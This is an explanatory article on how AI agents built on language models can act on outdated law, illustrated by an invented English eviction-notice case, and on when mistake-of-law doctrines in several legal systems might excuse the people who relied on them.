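# Outdated legal knowledge in AI agents and when ignorance of the law excuses

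## How an AI agent comes to act on outdated law

An AI agent is software, built on a large language model, that takes actions for someone. It might send notices, file forms or pay bills, whereas a chatbot would only answer questions. Legislatures keep changing the laws that govern many of these actions, so an agent can break the law by following an outdated version of it. A court or regulator then has to decide which people or companies are responsible for the violation.

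Criminal law starts from the maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse, and most of the exceptions depend on what the defendant believed and why. How far these rules apply to AI agents depends partly on the technical reasons an agent got the law wrong.

### An eviction notice in June 2026

Suppose a letting platform in England uses an AI agent to handle landlords' paperwork, and the underlying model's training data end in mid-2025. In June 2026 a landlord asks for a flat back, and the agent serves the tenant with a "section 21" notice. Section 21 of the Housing Act 1988 allowed "no-fault evictions", in which a landlord could end an assured shorthold tenancy, the usual kind of private tenancy, without giving a reason. The notice could have been valid a year earlier, but the *Renters' Rights Act 2025* abolished assured shorthold tenancies. *What makes a section 21 notice invalid*, an advice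 page from the housing charity Shelter, gives 1 May 2026 as the date on which section 21 notices ended in the private rented sector.

The landlord here is the user, the person the agent acts for. The platform is the deployer, the business that offers the agent to users. The developer is the company that trained the model.

The old law still applies in some cases. According to Shelter, a private landlord who served a valid section 21 notice before 1 May could still rely on it if court proceedings began in time (by 31 July 2026 at the latest), and social landlords such as housing associations can keep serving these notices until 2027. The example therefore assumes that the landlord is private and that nobody had served the tenant any notice before May.

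If the landlord relies on the notice in court, the tenant has a defence. A landlord who wants a tenant out must now use the "section 8" process, which requires a legally recognised ground such as rent arrears. Trying to end a tenancy by a possession notice outside that process is a breach, for which the local council can fine the landlord up to £7,000. The government's statutory guidance, *Civil penalties under the Renters' Rights Act 2025 and other housing legislation* (2025), sets the starting point at £6,000. The agent could expose the landlord to this fine without using the official form, because companion guidance for councils, *Enforcement of the tenancy system under the Renters' Rights Act 2025*, also counts a text or WhatsApp message that claims to require the tenant to leave.

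Councils can fine anyone who acts, or purports to act, on the landlord's behalf, so they could fine the platform too. The guidance exempts legal representatives, but a letting platform is presumably not one. It would be harder to argue that the developer acts on behalf of a landlord it has never heard of.

An agent that serves one bad notice will probably serve the same notice on other tenants, and the civil penalties guidance lets councils impose separate penalties for the same breach in different properties. A landlord who breaches these duties again within five years of a penalty, or continues the breach for more than 28 days after one, commits an offence and can be prosecuted or given a penalty of up to £40,000.

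The case is invented, but landlords do use AI agents for this sort of correspondence. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a North Carolina tenant, Laura Mack, who owed $4,000 in rent. Her landlord's AI agent, Olivia, emailed her an extension. The landlord evicted her anyway, and she says the leasing office told her that Olivia had granted the extension by mistake. The dispute did not involve outdated law.

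### Why the model does not notice

A language model learns from a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters until the model predicts that text well, and the parameters then stay fixed. The training data contain little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff.

An AI model can be in use long after its training data ends. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), which tested models on German statutes, puts the training cutoffs of both ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 before November 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT-5.1 in November 2025, so its knowledge of the law was already about a year old at release. Newer models with later cutoffs have since replaced both, but developers need time to train and test a model, and customers then use it for months. It is not unusual for a model used in June 2026 to have training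 data that ends in mid-2025. Prior and colleagues found no reliable public cutoff date for DeepSeek's models, so deployers can't be sure how old those models' legal knowledge is.

In mid-2025 many web pages correctly explained how to serve a section 21 notice. A model trained on those pages has a strong tendency to give the same explanation, and Parliament's later repeal of section 21 doesn't change the model's parameters. Its stored knowledge doesn't distinguish a provision that is still in force from one repealed since training. To catch the error, the agent would have to compare today's date with its cutoff, infer that the law may have changed, and look it up. A deployer can build an agent to do that, but by default it may well not happen. Prior and colleagues gave their models a fixed sentence to return when they lacked the information to answer. On 115 questions about provisions amended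 after the cutoff, ChatGPT-5.1 never returned that sentence and Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned it 22 times. Mostly the models stated the superseded rule with confidence.

In the letting example, the bill to abolish section 21 was before Parliament and much discussed in mid-2025, so the training data very likely contain plenty about a planned abolition. They cannot include the fact that the bill passed and took effect on 1 May 2026. A lawyer with the same knowledge who had been away for a year would check the current law before serving a notice. This makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the error, even though the amendment itself came after the cutoff.

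### Four causes of error, and invented law

The amendment may have come after the model's training data was collected, as in the letting example. Prior and colleagues call this post-cutoff staleness. A newer model would fix it until the next amendment, and a reliable way to look up current law might also fix it.

A model can also apply the wrong version of a law even when it can tell the old version from the new. Courts generally apply the law in force when the relevant events took place, so they may still be applying a statute years after its repeal. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on Chinese judgments issued between 2022 and 2024, after the Civil Code of 2021 had replaced several older statutes. Half the cases were governed by the old statutes and half by the new code. A 2023 judgment might, for instance, concern a guarantee from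 2016. The models could usually tell an old provision from its replacement, but they mostly failed on cases governed by the old law, usually because they applied the new code. Researchers call this preference for the newer text recency bias. Suppose a landlord served a valid section 21 notice in April 2026, and in June an agent with fully up-to-date training told him that such notices no longer count. If he believed it and let the 31 July deadline pass, he would lose a right he still had. More recent training data would not prevent this error and could make it more likely.

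Retrieval, or fetching legal texts while the model is working, can itself return the wrong text. Prior and colleagues found that ordinary web search was an unreliable remedy. The sources are part of the problem. The official online copy of the *Renters' Rights Act 2025* carries a warning that revised legislation on the site may not be fully up to date, and one version of its contents page is marked as current only for changes in force by 13 April 2026, a little over two weeks before section 21 notices ended. Shelter's page opens with the abolition of these notices, but further down it says in the present tense that a landlord can serve one without giving a reason, because the page also covers social housing and older notices. A person reading from the top will understand this. But many retrieval systems split pages into passages and give the model only those that seem relevant, so the model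 could easily receive the later statement without the news of the abolition.

An agent can also get the law wrong for reasons unrelated to its knowledge cutoff. Under the old rules, a section 21 notice was invalid if, among other things, the landlord had not protected the tenant's deposit in an authorised scheme. An agent that served a notice in April 2026 despite an unprotected deposit would have misread the law in force at the time.

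These causes can produce the same document. The June notice could have come from a model working from memory or from a web search that turned up a landlord's guide from 2024, and only a record of what the agent fetched would show which. The difference matters for blame because different people could have prevented each error. If the agent worked from memory, the obvious question is why the platform used a year-old model for legal notices with no way to look anything up. If the agent did search, the question is why the platform chose the sources it did.

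Outdated law is harder to catch than invented law. Landlord Law Blog describes AI "hallucination" as confident answers that are entirely fabricated, including cases and citations that do not exist, and tells of tenants who trust such answers over the lawyers and letting agents who correct them. Anyone who looks up an invented law will find nothing, but outdated law passes that first check. Section 21 was in the statute book, the form was real, and many guides written in good faith explained how to use it. People forget that they also need to check whether the provision was in force on the relevant date.

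### Mistakes of law, mistakes of fact

A mistake of law is a false belief about what the law forbids, requires or permits, and it includes ignorance that a law exists. A mistake of fact is a false belief about anything else. A landlord who thinks in June 2026 that section 21 is still available to him has made a mistake of law. A letting agency that knows about the abolition, but serves a section 21 notice because its records wrongly list the owner as a housing association, has made a mistake of fact. Although the two notices are identical, criminal law is usually more lenient toward the agency, on the view that people can be expected to know the rules but not every circumstance.

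An AI agent's mistake about the law can look like a mistake of fact. If nothing tells the model today's date, it may assume it is still mid-2025 and describe the law correctly for that date. This probably does not help the landlord, who knows the actual date.

Either kind of mistake can help a defendant in two ways. It can show that the defendant lacked the state of mind the offense requires (the mental element), or it can excuse conduct that meets every element of the offense.

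The 2025 Act has examples of both. Suppose the agent had instead used a section 8 notice, relying on rent arrears that met the old version of the arrears ground but not the amended one. Under the Act, a landlord commits an offence if he relies on a ground that he knows will fail in court, or is reckless about whether it will, and the tenant then leaves within four months without a court order. The starting penalty is £30,000. A landlord who sincerely believed in the old threshold did not *know* that the ground would fail, so he did not commit the knowing form of the offence. Whether he was reckless is less clear. According to the enforcement guidance, recklessness goes beyond making a mistake and suggests an unjustified risk, but its final meaning is for courts and tribunals to decide. Letting an agent send eviction notices when nobody has checked the age of its legal knowledge could plausibly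 be such a risk. There is also a lesser breach, with a starting penalty of £6,000, for relying on a ground without *reasonably* believing that the landlord will get possession. A sincere but mistaken landlord avoids this breach only if a sensible person could have made the same mistake.

A defendant with an excuse is acquitted even though the prosecution has proved everything it has to prove, because the law accepts his reason. *Renters’ Rights Act 2025*, a briefing from the barristers' chambers Cornerstone Barristers, describes such a defence for unlicensed houses in multiple occupation (roughly, shared houses). The Act extends it to superior landlords, whose tenants sublet the property. They have a defence if they did not know, and had a reasonable excuse for not knowing, that the building was a shared house, or if they had some other reasonable excuse for the missing licence.

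Neither route looks open for the June notice. The official guidance includes no state-of-mind requirement for serving a possession notice outside the section 8 process, and no "reasonable excuse" defence. Its most lenient advice is that councils should not usually act over a simple slip, such as a spelling error, in an otherwise valid section 8 notice, which does not cover a section 21 notice. The landlord's belief affects only the size of the penalty, which should be higher under the civil penalties guidance if the offender "knew, or ought to have known" of the breach. The landlord may truthfully say that he did not know, but he will find it harder to deny that he ought to have known, since the government published a plain guide, *Enforcement measures for landlords*, on the day the new rules began. The platform should find that harder still, because the guidance sets a higher standard of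 professionalism for landlords who let many properties as a business, and a council could easily apply the same standard to a company whose business is letting.

### Why civil claims mostly ignore the mistake

A council's penalty is civil in name, but its stated purposes include punishment and deterrence, and for this breach the council must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. But in most claims between private parties, a mistake cannot be used in either way, because the court is deciding who holds a right or who should bear a loss, and it can do that without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. When the tenant disputes the section 21 notice, the judge decides whether the notice is valid, and the landlord's good faith does not make it valid. Somebody who breaks a contract is normally liable whether or not he understood what the law required.

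Negligence law compares the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person in his position, so an honest misunderstanding is no defence if a careful person would have avoided it. Exceptions such as fraud, where the claimant must prove that the defendant knew his statement was false or did not care whether it was true, are a small part of civil law. If the landlord pays the £6,000 and tries to recover it from the platform, the platform will gain little by replying that its agent followed the law as it stood in 2025, because that is the landlord's complaint.

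## When the law excuses people who did not know it

### A sailor and a statute he had never heard of

On 27 June 1799, off the coast of Africa, a sailor named Bailey shot at Henry Truscott. Malicious shooting was already a serious crime on land, but the law on offences at sea had gaps, and Parliament had just passed an Act to close them. The Act received royal assent on 10 May, less than seven weeks before the shooting, and news of it could not have reached Bailey's ship.

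Lord Eldon, who tried the case that December, told the jury that Bailey was guilty in strict law if he had done what the prosecution alleged. His ignorance of the Act could at most justify a recommendation to mercy. The jury convicted him. Early in 1800 almost all the senior judges met to discuss the case and agreed that it would be proper to apply for a pardon, because Bailey could not have known about the Act.

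*R v Bailey* is probably the closest case in the old law reports to a knowledge cutoff. Parliament changed the law while Bailey was out of reach, much as it can change the law after a model's training data end. Bailey had no way to check, whereas the letting platform's agent and the landlord could both have looked up the abolition of section 21. But in another way his excuse was weaker, because he must have known that shooting at people was wrong, even if he did not know that this particular statute applied to him. A landlord would have no similar reason to suspect that serving an eviction notice was wrong.

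The pardon also left the rule unchanged. It was a favour from the Crown, and no defendant had a right to one. Since then, courts and legislatures have slowly worked out which defendants deserve an acquittal.

### Why courts keep the rule

The maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse comes from Roman civil law. According to Scott England, in *The Mistaken Law of Mistakes of Law* (2024), all Roman citizens had to know the basic rules that any civilised person could work out, but minors, women, the poor and soldiers away on duty, among others, could plead ignorance of the more technical law specific to the city of Rome. English judges later applied the maxim to crimes and dropped these exceptions. In 1231 a court imprisoned a man for entering land that he wrongly believed was his, even though he was acting on his lawyer's advice.

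Courts originally refused to excuse ignorance of the law on the grounds that anybody could find out what the law was. In a 1790 case before the Court of Appeals of Virginia, a ship's master had supposedly been heading for a customs office that no longer existed. Opposing counsel argued that the doors of the legislature were open to everyone, so ignorance of a statute was no excuse. This was plausible when the common law had nine felonies, all of them obvious wrongs such as murder and arson. *General Principles*, a section of Joshua Dressler's textbook *Understanding Criminal Law*, concludes that the argument no longer holds because a growing body of legislation prohibits otherwise lawful conduct. A decent person can easily fail to guess that such a law exists.

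Courts now justify convicting people who did not know the law more by the incentives this creates. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, admitted in *The Common Law* (1881) that many offenders could not have known they were breaking the law. He thought that excusing them would encourage ignorance, and that the public interest outweighed justice to the individual. Discouraging ignorance is a good reason to convict people who never checked the law, but a poor reason to convict people who did. Chin, Fontaine and colleagues (2014), in *The Mistake of Law Defense and an Unconstitutional Provision of the Model Penal Code*, point out that a defence for people who rely on official advice gives everyone a reason to seek that advice.

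Another objection is that a defendant can easily claim not to have known the law, and a court may struggle to show that he is lying. But juries already decide what defendants knew or intended in fraud trials. A court can also allow the excuse only on grounds it can check, such as what an official told the defendant and whether a careful person would have believed it.

The legal theorist Jerome Hall argued, more subtly, that laws are unavoidably vague and people can disagree about their meaning forever, so somebody, usually a court, has to settle it. If a sincere misreading were an excuse, he said, the law would mean whatever each defendant thought it meant. But a court can excuse a defendant without adopting his reading. It can rule that the conduct was illegal all along, acquit him because his mistake was reasonable, and convict the next person who does the same thing.

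None of these arguments removes the moral difficulty. Amirthalingam (2002) argues in *Ignorance of Law, Criminal Culpability and Moral Innocence* that the rule sometimes punishes people who have done nothing morally wrong, and that courts should be free to consider reasonable ignorance.

Hall's argument hardly applies to someone who follows a repealed statute, because he is not setting his own opinion above the law. The incentive argument is stronger than usual in his case, since checking whether a statute is still in force is normally much easier than working out what an obscure one means.

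### Laws the defendant had no chance to know

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. Many states have adopted some version of its provision on mistakes of law. Under section 2.04(3), a defendant who believed his conduct was lawful has a defence in two situations. He must prove on the balance of probabilities that one of them applied.

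The first concerns laws that were not available. The defendant must not have known of the enactment that defines the offence, and it must not have been "published or otherwise reasonably made available" before he acted. Under this wording, Bailey could have argued that nobody could have read the Act off the coast of Africa. But it is unclear from the wording whether printing the Act in London counts as publication, and if it does, he loses however far away he was.

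Britain has a narrower rule for statutory instruments, the regulations ministers make under Acts of Parliament. Under the Statutory Instruments Act 1946, a person accused of breaking one has a defence if the government had not yet issued it, unless the authorities had taken reasonable steps to publicise it.

Neither provision would help a landlord whose agent missed a change in the law because of its knowledge cutoff. Both depend on what the government did to make the law available, not on what a developer included in the agent's training data. The *Renters' Rights Act 2025* had been public for months when section 21 notices ended.

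The U.S. Supreme Court went further for one defendant in *Lambert v. California* (1957). A Los Angeles ordinance required anyone with a felony conviction who stayed in the city for more than five days to register with the police. Lambert, who had a forgery conviction, had lived there for over seven years. Police arrested her on suspicion of another offense and found that she had never registered. The trial court refused to hear her evidence that she did not know about the duty to register. It fined her $250 and put her on probation for three years.

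The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. It held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, required proof that she knew, or probably knew, of the duty. The California Supreme Court later held the same sections of the ordinance unconstitutional.

*Lambert* is of limited use to people who relied on an agent with old training data, even though a new duty to register or file something is the kind of rule such an agent would miss. The majority stressed that Lambert had been wholly passive, and that nothing about living in a city would prompt a person to ask about registration. It expressly distinguished licensing laws and other rules for business. A landlord who serves a notice has acted, and in a business that everyone knows is regulated. Justice Frankfurter, dissenting, predicted that the decision would become "a derelict on the waters of the law".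 He was largely right, since courts have seldom applied it outside similar facts.

### Relying on a statute that has gone

The Code's second situation is reliance on an official statement of the law. The defendant must really have relied on the statement, and it must have been reasonable to do so. The statement must appear in one of four places:

- a statute or other enactment
- a judicial decision, opinion or judgment
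- an administrative order or grant of permission
- an official interpretation by the officer or body responsible for interpreting, administering or enforcing the law that defines the offence

Finally, the statement must be "afterward determined to be invalid or erroneous". In the standard example, a statute permits some activity, a person does it, and a court then strikes the statute down. Without the defence, he could be convicted for something the statute permitted when he did it.

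Julio Marrero's case tested the limits of this idea in New York. Marrero was a federal prison guard in Connecticut, and in 1977 police arrested him in a Manhattan social club with a loaded pistol and no permit. State law exempted "peace officers", a term that included guards at "any penal correctional institution", and Marrero took this to cover federal prisons. His reading was plausible, and *When Mistake-of-Law Is a Defense*, another section of Dressler's textbook, notes that three of the six judges who first considered the exemption agreed with him. The other three formed the majority on appeal, so the case went to trial, where the judge refused to let the jury consider his mistake.

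In *People v. Marrero* (1987), the New York Court of Appeals upheld Marrero's conviction by four votes to three. New York's statute leaves out the words "afterward determined to be invalid or erroneous", but the majority decided the legislature had intended the same limit. On that reading, the defence covered people who followed a law that permitted their conduct and later turned out to be defective, so it did not cover Marrero, because the law he followed had never permitted his conduct. The dissenters thought the majority had ignored the plain words of the statute, and saw no point in punishing a man who had tried to obey the law and reasonably misread it.

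The landlord in June 2026 has a stronger excuse than Marrero, because Section 21 had allowed these notices and his agent understood it correctly. But under the Code's wording, his defense would probably still fail, for two reasons.

First, Parliament abolished section 21 as a change of policy, and nobody determined that it was invalid or erroneous. The old text still correctly states the law for earlier notices. The landlord's error was to think that the section was still in force, and nothing in its text said that it would be.

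Second, the Code is written for someone who acts first and learns afterwards that the statement was bad. Here the repeal came in May, before the notice was served in June. Even if a judge generously treated the repeal as a kind of "determination," it would still have come too early.

An older American statute suggests that it matters whether someone acted before or after the law changed. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 protects people who comply in good faith with a rule of the securities regulator. The protection survives if the regulator amends or rescinds the rule "after such act or omission", as Chin and colleagues quote it. Congress anticipated that rules would change, and it protected people who acted before the change.

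So the defence of reliance on a statute gives little help to a defendant whose legal knowledge is outdated. He would have a stronger defence if he could find an official statement made after the repeal, such as a government web page that still described the old rule in June, because that page, unlike the statute, would have been wrong on the day he read it.

### Advice from officials

American courts did not always excuse people who relied on officials. In *Hopkins v. State* (1949), a minister had put up a sign advertising that he performed weddings, and the local prosecutor had told him that the sign was legal. Maryland's highest court upheld his conviction, holding that a public official's advice could not excuse an act that broke the law.

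The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this approach ten years later in *Raley v. Ohio*. The chairman of a state commission investigating "subversive activities" told four witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. They refused, and Ohio prosecuted them for it. The state's supreme court then pointed to an Ohio statute the chairman had apparently overlooked, which gave such witnesses immunity from prosecution. Since their answers could not be used against them, they had never had the right to stay silent. The U.S. Supreme Court held that convicting people for using a privilege the state had told them they had was an indefensible sort of entrapment.

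In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed a civil rights leader's conviction for demonstrating "near" a courthouse because the police had told him where he could stand. B. Elton Cox had brought a crowd to a courthouse where 23 students were being held after picketing segregated lunch counters. The police chief told him to keep the crowd on the far side of the street, 101 feet from the building, and Cox did so.

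Both cases involved civil liberties, but the Court applied the same principle to ordinary business in *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973). The company had dumped waste in a river, which an 1899 statute banned. The Army Corps of Engineers, which administered the statute, had long treated the ban as covering only waste that obstructed shipping. By the time of the prosecution, court decisions had made the Corps's view hard to defend. The Supreme Court ruled that the dumping was illegal, but that the company must be allowed to show that the Corps had misled it. This answers Hall in practice, because the Court fixed the meaning of the law and still left room to excuse someone who had misunderstood it.

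This case is the best American authority for a defendant misled by an outdated official text. The Corps's regulations had fallen behind the case law, and a good lawyer could have discovered that. Chin and colleagues read this case and *Raley* to mean that private citizens do not have to know the law better than the officials who administer it.

Lower courts usually require four things: a government official told the defendant that the conduct was legal, the defendant actually relied on this, he did so in good faith, and his reliance was reasonable given who the official was and what was said. The last requirement rules out many claims. According to *When Mistake-of-Law Is a Defense*, a person with a felony conviction may be able to rely on her probation officer's assurance that she can own a hunting rifle, but not on the same assurance from a state game official. A driver cannot rely on an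 emergency telephone operator who tells her to ignore a police officer's order to stop.

Some defendants also lose because their lawyers plead the wrong version of the defence. Some states that copied the Model Penal Code accept only written advice, or refuse the defence for strict liability offences, which require no guilty state of mind. The constitutional defence has neither limit, but Chin and colleagues found that lawyers sometimes plead only the state statute, so courts convict defendants who might have won under the Constitution.

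Canada's test is stricter in requiring the defendant to have considered the legal consequences of his actions. In *Lévis v. Tétreault* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed a defence called officially induced error. After considering those consequences, the defendant must have made a mistake of law, or of mixed law and fact, and he must have relied on reasonable but wrong advice from an appropriate official. If he proves all this, the judge stays the proceedings, which ends the case without an acquittal.

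A company in that case had used a vehicle without paying its registration fees. It said it had been waiting for a renewal notice because an official had told it that one would come by post. The court rejected the excuse because the official had described how the office sent out notices, and the company had never asked what its legal duty was. On this approach, a landlord who left the law to someone else and never thought about whether the notice was legal would probably fail at an early stage.

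English law has no general defence of this kind, but judges can halt a prosecution that would be an abuse of the court's process. They did so in *Postermobile v Brent* (1997), where council planning officers had told a company that its temporary advertising hoardings needed no consent.

English judges have also seen how an official website can mislead. In *R v Chambers* (2008), a man pleaded guilty to an offence involving smuggled tobacco, and a court ordered him to pay £66,120, the value of the unpaid duty. When he appealed, the prosecution relied on excise regulations from 1992. The Court of Appeal had sent the parties a draft judgment upholding the order when a government lawyer happened to see it. She knew that the 1992 regulations no longer applied to tobacco. New ones had replaced them in June 2001, more than five years before the offence.

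Prosecuting counsel had taken the old text from the government's legislation website. He then found that two commercial databases would have misled him too. The court quashed the order because the prosecution had never asked the trial judge for the findings that the newer regulations required. The judges said that ignorance of the law was no excuse, but that it was "profoundly unsatisfactory if the law itself is not practically accessible". They noted that Parliament and ministers had produced more than 15,000 pages of new legislation in 2005 alone, and that courts often depended on the parties to tell them which version applied.

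The mistake in *Chambers* was the prosecution's, so the court did not have to decide what would happen to a trader who trusted the same website. He would have a weak defence under the Model Penal Code, because the site showed a superseded enactment and its publisher was not responsible for enforcing tobacco duty. He would have a better chance under the fairness reasoning in the river case. Even then, a court would ask whether the site carried a warning that its text might be out of date, as the official copy of the *Renters' Rights Act 2025* does.

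### Advice from lawyers

In the same year as *Hopkins*, Delaware's highest court excused a man who had relied on a private lawyer. The defendant in *Long v. State* (1949) got a divorce in Arkansas, consulted a Delaware attorney who told him it was valid, and then remarried in Delaware. Delaware did not recognise the divorce and prosecuted him for bigamy. The court reversed his conviction, holding that a defendant has an excuse if he made a diligent, good-faith effort to learn the law, using means at least as appropriate as any the legal system offers, and then relied on the result.

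Most American courts have not followed *Long*. *When Mistake-of-Law Is a Defense* states the general rule that relying on a private lawyer's advice is no excuse, but criticizes it because society is arguably better off when people ask lawyers than when they interpret statutes themselves. The usual objection to allowing the excuse is that defendants would shop for a lawyer willing to approve their conduct. The textbook treats this danger as exaggerated, since lawyers who help with fraud risk discipline or prosecution. It gives more weight to the objection that courts would have to decide whether a newly qualified lawyer or a non-specialist was good enough, though a jury could still decide whether the defendant had made reasonable efforts. Courts that do not excuse reliance on a lawyer are unlikely to excuse reliance on a chatbot.

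New Jersey's criminal code includes a defence similar to the one in *Long*. The defendant must have diligently pursued "all means available" to find out whether the offence covered his conduct, and honestly concluded that it did not, in circumstances where a law-abiding and prudent person would have concluded the same. He must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the Model Penal Code's. A landlord who never checked whether section 21 was still in force could hardly claim to have pursued all means available.

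In German law, the excuse can apply whatever the source of the mistake. Under section 17 of the German Criminal Code, a person who did not realise that he was doing wrong is not guilty if he could not have avoided the mistake. If he could have avoided it, the court convicts him but may reduce the sentence. In *Bemerkungen zum Verbotsirrtum und seiner Vermeidbarkeit* ("Remarks on mistakes about prohibition and their avoidability"), the criminal law scholar Ingeborg Puppe explains that courts require a person who has reason to doubt that his plan is legal to look into it, for example by asking a lawyer, and to wait for an answer.

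German courts used to automatically hold it against a defendant if he had never sought legal advice. They now consider what a conscientious expert would have told him. Puppe objects that this could let a defendant off because an imaginary adviser might have got the law wrong. The dispute matters less when a law has clearly been repealed. A competent lawyer asked about section 21 in June 2026 would have said it had been repealed, so the landlord could have avoided the mistake under either approach.

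Under a German legal doctrine, someone who takes up an activity that he knows, or should know, has special rules must learn those rules in advance. If he doesn't, he has no excuse, even if he could no longer have avoided the mistake when he acted. Of the doctrines discussed here, this one fits outdated knowledge best. The platform's agent may have had no reason to doubt section 21 when it drafted the notice, but the platform could have prepared for changes in housing law long before.

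Puppe is more lenient in the reverse case, where a high court widens an offence while deciding the defendant's own case. German courts usually accept that the defendant's mistake was unavoidable. Puppe argues that he made no mistake, because the old interpretation was the law until the court changed it. This would not help the landlord, because the change came before he acted.

The European Union is much harsher on companies that break competition law. In *Schenker* (C-681/11, 2013), freight companies in Austria had fixed prices. Their lawyers had told them the arrangement was lawful, and an Austrian court had approved it under national cartel law. The EU's Court of Justice held that neither a lawyer's advice nor a national competition authority's decision lets a company escape a fine. A company acts intentionally or negligently if it cannot have been unaware that its conduct restricted competition,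 whether or not it knew this was illegal. National authorities may still choose not to fine a company in exceptional cases.

The difference from Germany partly reflects who the defendants are. Section 17 is about whether a human being deserves blame and perhaps prison, while *Schenker* was about fines on large businesses that could afford good advice. A deployer facing a regulator's fine is more likely to be treated like the businesses in *Schenker*.

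### Offences that require knowledge of the law

A few offences require the defendant to have known that the conduct was illegal, so a defendant who did not know this is not guilty and needs no excuse.

John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns after attending seminars run by tax protesters. He said he had come to believe that wages were not income. It is a federal crime to "willfully" fail to file, and the trial judge told the jury that only a reasonable mistake could excuse him. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong. Willfulness in tax law means intentionally violating a legal duty that one knows about, so even an unreasonable belief is a defense if it is sincere. Cheek's separate belief that the tax laws were unconstitutional was not a defense, because it showed that he had studied the law and knew what it required. The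 Court added that the more unreasonable a belief is, the less likely a jury is to think it sincere. At his retrial, the jury convicted Cheek.

A taxpayer who sincerely relied on last year's rules would therefore have a strong defence to a charge of willful evasion, however careless he had been, though he would still owe the tax. But offences like this are unusual, and legislatures can change them. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that people who split up cash transactions to avoid bank reports were guilty only if they knew this was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months.

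Ignorance of the law is usually no excuse when an offence is defined with an ordinary word such as "knowingly". In *Grant v. Borg* (1982), the House of Lords considered the offence of knowingly staying in Britain after permission to remain has expired. It refused to read "knowingly" as requiring knowledge of the relevant law as well as the facts.

A prosecutor might use that case against the landlord who relied on the old threshold for rent arrears. The landlord could reply that he is pleading a mistake about the arrears ground, not ignorance of the offence itself. The prosecution must prove, among other things, that he knew the ground would fail in court or was reckless about whether it would.

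Scott England draws the same distinction for American law. A mistake about whether conduct is a crime is normally irrelevant, but a mistake about some other law can prevent prosecutors from proving an element of the crime. In theft, for example, a person who misunderstands the law of ownership and takes property he thinks is his does not intend to take someone else's. Courts often confuse the two kinds of mistake. England reviewed the 25 states whose rules on guilty states of mind are based on the Model Penal Code and found that the great majority had departed from it in ways that make convictions easier.

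### Whose advice excuses, and where

| Rule | Defendant's own reading | Private lawyer | Official responsible for the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, section 2.04(3) | No | No | Yes, for an official interpretation, order or permission |
| U.S. Constitution (*Raley*, *Cox*) | No | No | Yes, even if the advice was oral |
| New York (*Marrero*) | No | No | Yes, if officially issued |
| Delaware (*Long*) | Not without a diligent inquiry | Yes, after a diligent inquiry in good faith | Presumably, on the same terms |
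| New Jersey | Only after using all available means, and if a prudent person would agree | Yes, if it formed part of such an inquiry | Yes, for an official statement |
| Germany, section 17 | Only if the mistake was unavoidable | Often, if the lawyer was competent and trustworthy | Usually |
| Canada (*Lévis*) | No | No | Yes, and the judge stays the case |
| EU competition fines (*Schenker*) | No | No | Not a national authority's decision |
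| U.S. tax offences requiring willfulness (*Cheek*) | Yes, if sincere | Yes, if sincere | Yes, if sincere |

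## Whether relying on a private AI system can excuse

A defendant who relied on a commercial AI system starts from a weak position, because many courts refuse to excuse even a defendant who trusted his own lawyer, and the system has neither a licence to practise law nor any official standing. He may still have a defence where the court considers how hard he tried to learn the law, and he has a good one where the offence requires knowledge of the law.

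The English landlord faces a civil penalty that allows no excuse. To see whether relying on the agent would excuse him elsewhere, suppose that other legal systems had also abolished no-fault notices on 1 May 2026 and made serving one an offence. In the first case, he asks the letting platform's agent in June whether he can still use section 21, gets the answer yes, and tells it to go ahead. In the second, he asks the agent only to get his flat back, and it chooses the notice and sends it.

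### The landlord under four tests

The Model Penal Code's reliance defence requires an official statement of the law. The landlord cannot use it because a letting platform is not a public authority. The quality of the AI system and the care he took in questioning it make no difference.

His lawyer might reply that the agent had fetched a government page that still described the old rule, so the landlord relied on the page through the agent. The log of what the agent fetched would be his best evidence. But a landlord who never saw the page relied on a private company's summary of it, and a court could easily reject his excuse on that ground. If he read the page himself, he has an ordinary claim of reliance on an official, and the AI system hardly matters. The landlord who only asked for his flat back has an even weaker claim, because he may have had no view about section 21, only a vague assumption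 that whatever the agent did would be legal.

New Jersey's test allows reliance on advice from any source, but the landlord would have to show he had pursued all available means of learning the law. Asking an AI agent one question falls well short of that when the government's own guide is free to read. If he had also told the agent to search for the current law and then phoned a solicitor, he would look far more diligent, but he would almost certainly have learned of the repeal. The defence suits someone whose careful search led to the wrong answer, perhaps because the official online text had not been updated by 2 May, rather than someone who missed a well-publicised reform.

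A person also has to ask about the law before acting. Straight Arrow's *ChatGPT told him he wouldn’t face charges. Then came the arrest warrant* describes a New Jersey man who picked up a stranger's phone in a bar and tried to send himself money through its payment apps, but the transfers failed. According to his lawyer, Mary Warner, ChatGPT then told him that he would not face prosecution because no money had moved. There was already a warrant for his arrest when he came to her office. The answer was wrong, but it could not have excused him anyway because he asked only after the attempt.

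A German court would ask whether the landlord could have avoided his mistake. Busch (2020), in *Rechtsauskunft und strafrechtlicher Verantwortungsausschluss* ("Legal advice and the exclusion of criminal responsibility"), lists signs for and against trusting a legal adviser. The adviser should be expert and objective, and know all the facts. Bad signs include an off-the-cuff answer and advice that has since gone out of date. An AI agent answers within seconds, and an answer from old training data is already out of date when the user receives it.

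The court would probably convict the landlord, because a lawyer would have corrected his mistake, but he might well get a lighter sentence for having asked somebody. German law is more lenient when experts disagree. *Bewusstsein der Rechtswidrigkeit und Verbotsirrtum*, a set of teaching notes from strafrecht-online, uses a 2012 Cologne case about a doctor who circumcised a boy at his parents' request, firmly believing that this was legal. The point was in dispute at the time, and the court acquitted him because he could not have avoided the mistake. The landlord's case is different, because nobody disputed in June 2026 that section 21 notices had ended for private landlords.

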